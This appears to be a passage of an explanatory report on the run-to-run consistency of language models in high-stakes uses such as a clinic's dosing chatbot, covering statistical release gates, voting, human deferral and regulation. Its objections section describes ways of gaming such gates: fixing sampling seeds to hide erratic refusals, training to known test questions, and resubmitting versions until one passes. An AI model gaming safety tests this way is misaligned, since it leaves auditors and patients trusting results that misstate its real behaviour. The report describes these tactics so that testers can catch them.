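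A developer can easily satisfy a vaguer rule without improving the model. If the clinic required only "consistent answers", the developer could test the model at temperature 0 and then release it at temperature 1.

The limits should depend on how much harm a bad answer can do and whether anyone checks it first. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which Rabanser and four colleagues sent to the US standards agency NIST, argues that a chatbot handling financial transactions needs to be more consistent than an internal research assistant. It recommends learning from IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard that bases a system's target failure probability on the consequences of a dangerous failure.

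The length of the task matters too. If an agent takes 20 actions and each has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them is. Keeping the risk for the whole task to 1% would require a limit of about 0.05% per action.

### Showing that unsafe answers are rare

If a share r of answers is unsafe, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. After 300 independent runs with no unsafe answer, the clinic can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

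Repeated runs on one prompt provide less information than that. Suppose the 300 runs are 30 prompts run ten times each, and the intraclass correlation is 0.74, the median for the coding problems that Zhou and colleagues studied. The formula used earlier for repeated judgements of one answer gives:

effective number of runs = 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.74) = 39

The limit rises to 3/39, or about 8%. This conversion is rough because the formula describes the precision of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. A beta-binomial model with the same correlation gives a limit of about 5%.

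A more basic problem is that the auditor doesn't know the correlation. A test with no unsafe answers has no variation to split, and a figure from coding problems may not apply to doses. The cautious assumption is a correlation of 1, which means that each prompt produces an unsafe answer either always or never. Only the number of prompts then counts. The table shows the highest unsafe rate that is still plausible after 300 runs with no unsafe answer:

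| Prompts × runs | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.74 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 × 3 | 1% | 2.5% | 3% |
| 30 × 10 | 1% | 8% | 10% |

For this limit, the clinic should run 300 different questions once each. The result then doesn't depend on the correlation, although the questions still have to resemble the ones patients will ask.

A gate that allows no failures will also reject some good models. A model with a true unsafe rate of 0.1% has only a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the clinic instead does 474 runs and allows one unsafe answer, the gate is just as strict for a model at the 1% limit, but the model with the 0.1% rate passes 92% of the time. The clinic would still want to investigate that unsafe answer before release.

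Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Showing that an agent meets the 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy that Rabanser and colleagues want for high-stakes work would take between 3,000 and 300,000 different prompts with no failures. They note that aviation's target is at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a rate far too low to verify this way. At that level, approval has to rest partly on the design of the system around the model.

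### Showing that answers are consistent

Checking the limit on disagreement does require running each question more than once. Suppose, as with model C, that the unsettled questions split evenly between two outcomes and the rest never vary. The clinic wants a chatbot whose true disagreement rate is 10% to have only a 5% chance of passing, and one whose true rate is 5% to have an 80% chance. This takes about 93 questions with five runs each, and a pass mark of about 6.4% observed disagreement. The pass mark has to be below the 10% limit because the observed rate will sometimes fall below the true rate by chance.

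With only 40 questions, the pass mark would be about 4.5%, and the chatbot with a true rate of 5% would fail more than half the time. The chatbot in the invented audit, at 18%, would fail with either number of questions.

The clinic can combine the two tests by running 300 questions once and repeating 93 of them four more times, for 672 runs. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a more general way to find the most efficient design, which is to use generalizability theory to choose the numbers of questions and graders.

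### What to do with a model that fails

Lowering the temperature is the easiest remedy where the developer offers the setting. Setting it to 0 removed most of the disagreement in the models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran locally, but the model then always makes whichever decision was likelier. If a single token decides whether the model refuses, a model that refused a dangerous request 40% of the time will answer it every time. In the programming tests of GPT-4o, a temperature of 0 increased both the number of question neighbourhoods with no wrong answers and the number with a question that the model always got wrong.

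Taking a majority vote over several answers has a similar limit. The table compares a single run with a vote over five:

| Refusal rate, one run | Refusal rate, majority of five | Chance that two single runs disagree | Chance that two votes disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 18% | 2% |
| 60% | 68% | 48% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 6% | 32% | 11% |

Voting works well when the model is usually right. It hardly helps on the prompts where the model's answers vary most, and in the last row it makes the model more consistent by making it wrong more often. In the triage tests, GPT-5.2 on its own gave the wrong answer on all ten runs in 12 of 50 cases, so no vote could have raised its accuracy above 76%.

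When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, a rule that guards against it may be better than a majority vote. If the system runs the model five times and refuses whenever any run refuses, a harmful request that the model refuses half the time gets through only 3% of the time. However, a harmless request that the model refuses 5% of the time is then refused 23% of the time.

Votes are harder to use when an agent acts in the world. An agent can draft an action five times and choose the most common draft, but it has to do this before acting, because an action such as deleting a database may be irreversible. In a long task, it would have to stop and vote before every step that matters. Princeton University's response to NIST calls for rollback and undo mechanisms in systems without a human check. These would help with a wrong booking, but not with a dose of medicine that a parent has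 already given.

The clinic could pass all questions about children's doses to a pharmacist. The best evidence for human review comes from coding assistants. According to Princeton University, they have spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers check their work. If an action can't be undone, a person has to approve it before the agent takes it. Human review may not make the advice more consistent, though, because doctors often disagree with each other. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that researchers have barely measured how well people and agents work together on tasks with many steps.

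For irreversible actions, the safest remedy is to block the model's use where it behaves erratically, but the software has to detect those cases. If a filter catches 95% of questions about children's doses, one in 20 still reaches the model. Filters can be very consistent, as those behind Claude's refusals of dangerous biology requests were, but they can also block harmless research.

Retraining could fix the underlying problem, but it is the least predictable option, since changing only the training seed can shift results by several points. The clinic would have to repeat the whole test on the new model with fresh questions. Rabanser and colleagues are more hopeful about training aimed at consistency. They point out that calibration and safety have improved in recent models while consistency hasn't, and suspect that developers have trained only for the first two.

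Before trying any of these remedies, it makes sense to check whether the model has a clear rule to follow. Giving GPT-5.2 the text of a triage guideline reduced both its steady errors and its erratic ones. None of the other remedies has comparable evidence, although this result comes from one test with invented cases.

### Objections to gates

A model that is always wrong could pass a gate based on consistency alone. The clinic can avoid this by also requiring a minimum accuracy, or by using worst-at-5, the share of questions that the model gets right on all five runs. Grading mistakes can distort that measure badly. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that errors in a benchmark's answer key distort measures of reliability, especially calibration, more than they distort accuracy. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors,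 almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures. A tester should therefore check the answer key before failing a model.

Developers could also pass by fixing the sampling seed, so that repeats of a prompt always match. This hides the instability. Suppose a model refuses each harmful prompt 90% of the time. With a fixed seed, about one wording in ten would get a harmful answer every time, and a user who found such a wording could share it. A tester can expose this by running several versions of each prompt that differ only in a comma or a space, since each version is in effect a new draw. (A fixed seed does have one real benefit, which is that engineers can reproduce a reported failure more easily.)

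Developers may also train a model to pass the gate, which is a more difficult problem. If they know the questions, the model can learn those answers and remain erratic on similar questions. Using new questions from the same region that the developer hasn't seen solves most of this problem, but a developer could still pass by making repeated attempts. A model with a true unsafe rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 300-run test by luck. If a developer submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Keeping that overall chance at 5% would take about 530 runs per version. The clinic should therefore ask how many versions the developer tried. Training for consistency isn't bad in itself, and Rabanser and colleagues want developers to do it.

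Another objection is that the testing is expensive. For the clinic's eight regions, the combined test would take 2,400 questions and 5,376 runs. The runs are probably cheap for a chatbot, but clinicians have to write the questions and check the grading. For agents that spend an hour on each task, the runs may be the main expense. However, the clinic needs the full test only in regions where an inconsistent answer could do real harm. Bad models also fail quickly if the gate allows no unsafe answers. A model with an unsafe rate of 5% will on average fail by about the 20th run. The objection is stronger for low-stakes uses, where the cost of testing could easily exceed the harm it prevents.

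### What reviewers can see after release

If a chatbot gives a safe dose on 80% of runs, a pharmacist who checks one answer will usually find it safe, but can't tell from it what the next parent will get. According to Princeton University's response, New York City's government chatbot gave ten journalists different, incorrect answers to the same question in 2024. Any one of them alone would have seen a single confident answer. The response adds that a tribunal case from the same year, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, established that organisations are legally responsible for what their chatbots tell people.

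Reports of rare failures are also easy to dismiss. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure again, an engineer has to repeat the prompt 29 times if the failure happens on 10% of runs, and about 300 times if it happens on 1%. Five repeats without a failure are therefore a poor reason to close a report. The clinic should save the whole conversation, the settings, the date and the model version with every answer, because a later version may behave differently. Rabanser and colleagues recommend regular retesting for the same reason. They also propose a shared reporting system, like the one in aviation, that labels each incident by type of failure, such as inconsistency.

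### Letting disagreement trigger a review

The clinic could run each live question more than once and send it to a pharmacist if the answers differ. Suppose the chatbot gives a bad answer to a question on 10% of runs. With one run, a bad answer reaches the patient 10% of the time. With two runs, the answers differ 18% of the time, and both are bad 1% of the time.

Asking the model how confident it is would take less work, but Rabanser and colleagues report that on one of their two benchmarks, most models' stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

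The triage data show how well this kind of deferral might work in medicine. Janiszewski and colleagues didn't test it, but their published counts are enough to calculate what would happen if a nurse took over every case on which the ten runs disagreed:

| Method | Cases passed to a nurse | Share of all errors on those cases | Accuracy before | Accuracy on the remaining cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
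| Model alone | 20% | 30% | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| With web search | 26% | 39% | 70.6% | 75.7% |
| With guideline text | 12% | 76% | 91.8% | 97.7% |
| Answering guideline questions | 6% | 100% | 96.6% | 100% |

Deferral alone does little for the model because most of its errors are the same on every run. It works much better once a guideline has removed most of those errors. A clinic should therefore fix the consistent errors first and then use disagreement between runs to catch the remaining errors.

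These figures are optimistic in some ways. Ten runs per call would be expensive, and two or three would catch fewer of the unsettled cases. The last row is based on only three flagged cases, and the same system did far worse on cases from other sources. The calculation also does not estimate how often the nurse would be right.

### What medical device regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates software that counts as a medical device, published draft guidance on devices that use AI in January 2025. Its labelling advice recommends a confidence interval with every performance estimate, and separate results for important subgroups, such as those defined by age, sex, disease severity or the equipment that collected the data. The guidance lists repeated measurements among the study design details that manufacturers should describe, but the labelling advice sets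 no limit on how much repeated outputs may differ. The guidance isn't binding, and an FDA planning document puts the final version on the agency's lower-priority B-list.

A subgroup table would show that a chatbot is less accurate on questions about children, but not that it is less consistent. Manufacturers could add a column for the disagreement rate with little extra work if they already run each case several times.

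Chatbots and other generative AI raise the issue more directly, since their answers vary by design. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, testing before approval and monitoring afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the paper's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). A limit on disagreement could depend on the same two factors and be strictest for devices that place orders without a doctor's approval.

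### The EU's AI Act

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act comes closer to the subject. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle", and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

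The article does not specify how many repeats to run or how much variation to allow. Its wording is also ambiguous about erratic answers. A developer could argue that a system with 90% accuracy every month performs consistently, even if a user who asks the same question twice often gets different answers. The requirement about inconsistencies supports a stricter reading. The benchmarks and measurement methods that the Commission is supposed to encourage could settle the question, since the article leaves the details partly to them. The article also suggests backup or fail-safe plans as a way to make systems robust, which seems to cover passing unsettled cases to a person.

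The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These products include medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A new training run can alter a model's refusals considerably, so it matters whether retraining counts as a significant change in design.

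A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices out of that group and into another part of the Act (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026, *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*). For products in that part, the high-risk rules take effect only through further legislation.

### Guidance on testing

NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft on how to run benchmarks and report the results. The draft lists the number of trials per question as a setting the evaluator chooses. In Princeton University's comment, researchers object that the draft presents that choice mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they want evaluators to publish the variance between runs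 for each task. They also want evaluators to state whether a result is good enough for a tool that a person checks or for one that acts alone, since 90% accuracy may be enough for the first but not the second.

Both positions are defensible, because repeated runs add little to the precision of an average but are essential for finding out whether a model is erratic. NIST has shown that separating the two kinds of variation is practical. In its report AI 800-3, it fitted mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and split the variance into its sources.

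International guidance has the same gap. In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document on automated evaluations. It excludes tests of refusals and refers readers to other sources on the reliability of agents.

### The audits agreed with the White House

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to outside audits of their most advanced models in an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the accord calls for internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee everything. The accord creates no new legal requirements.

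The companies have since agreed to deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

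None of the published commitments mentions repeated runs or a limit on variation, and the companies will write the minimum standards themselves. An auditor could meet the terms of the accord by confirming that a company tests refusals, even if the company runs each prompt only once. The January standards would be a good place to require companies to run each prompt several times in the most dangerous regions and to give auditors the result of every run instead of an average.
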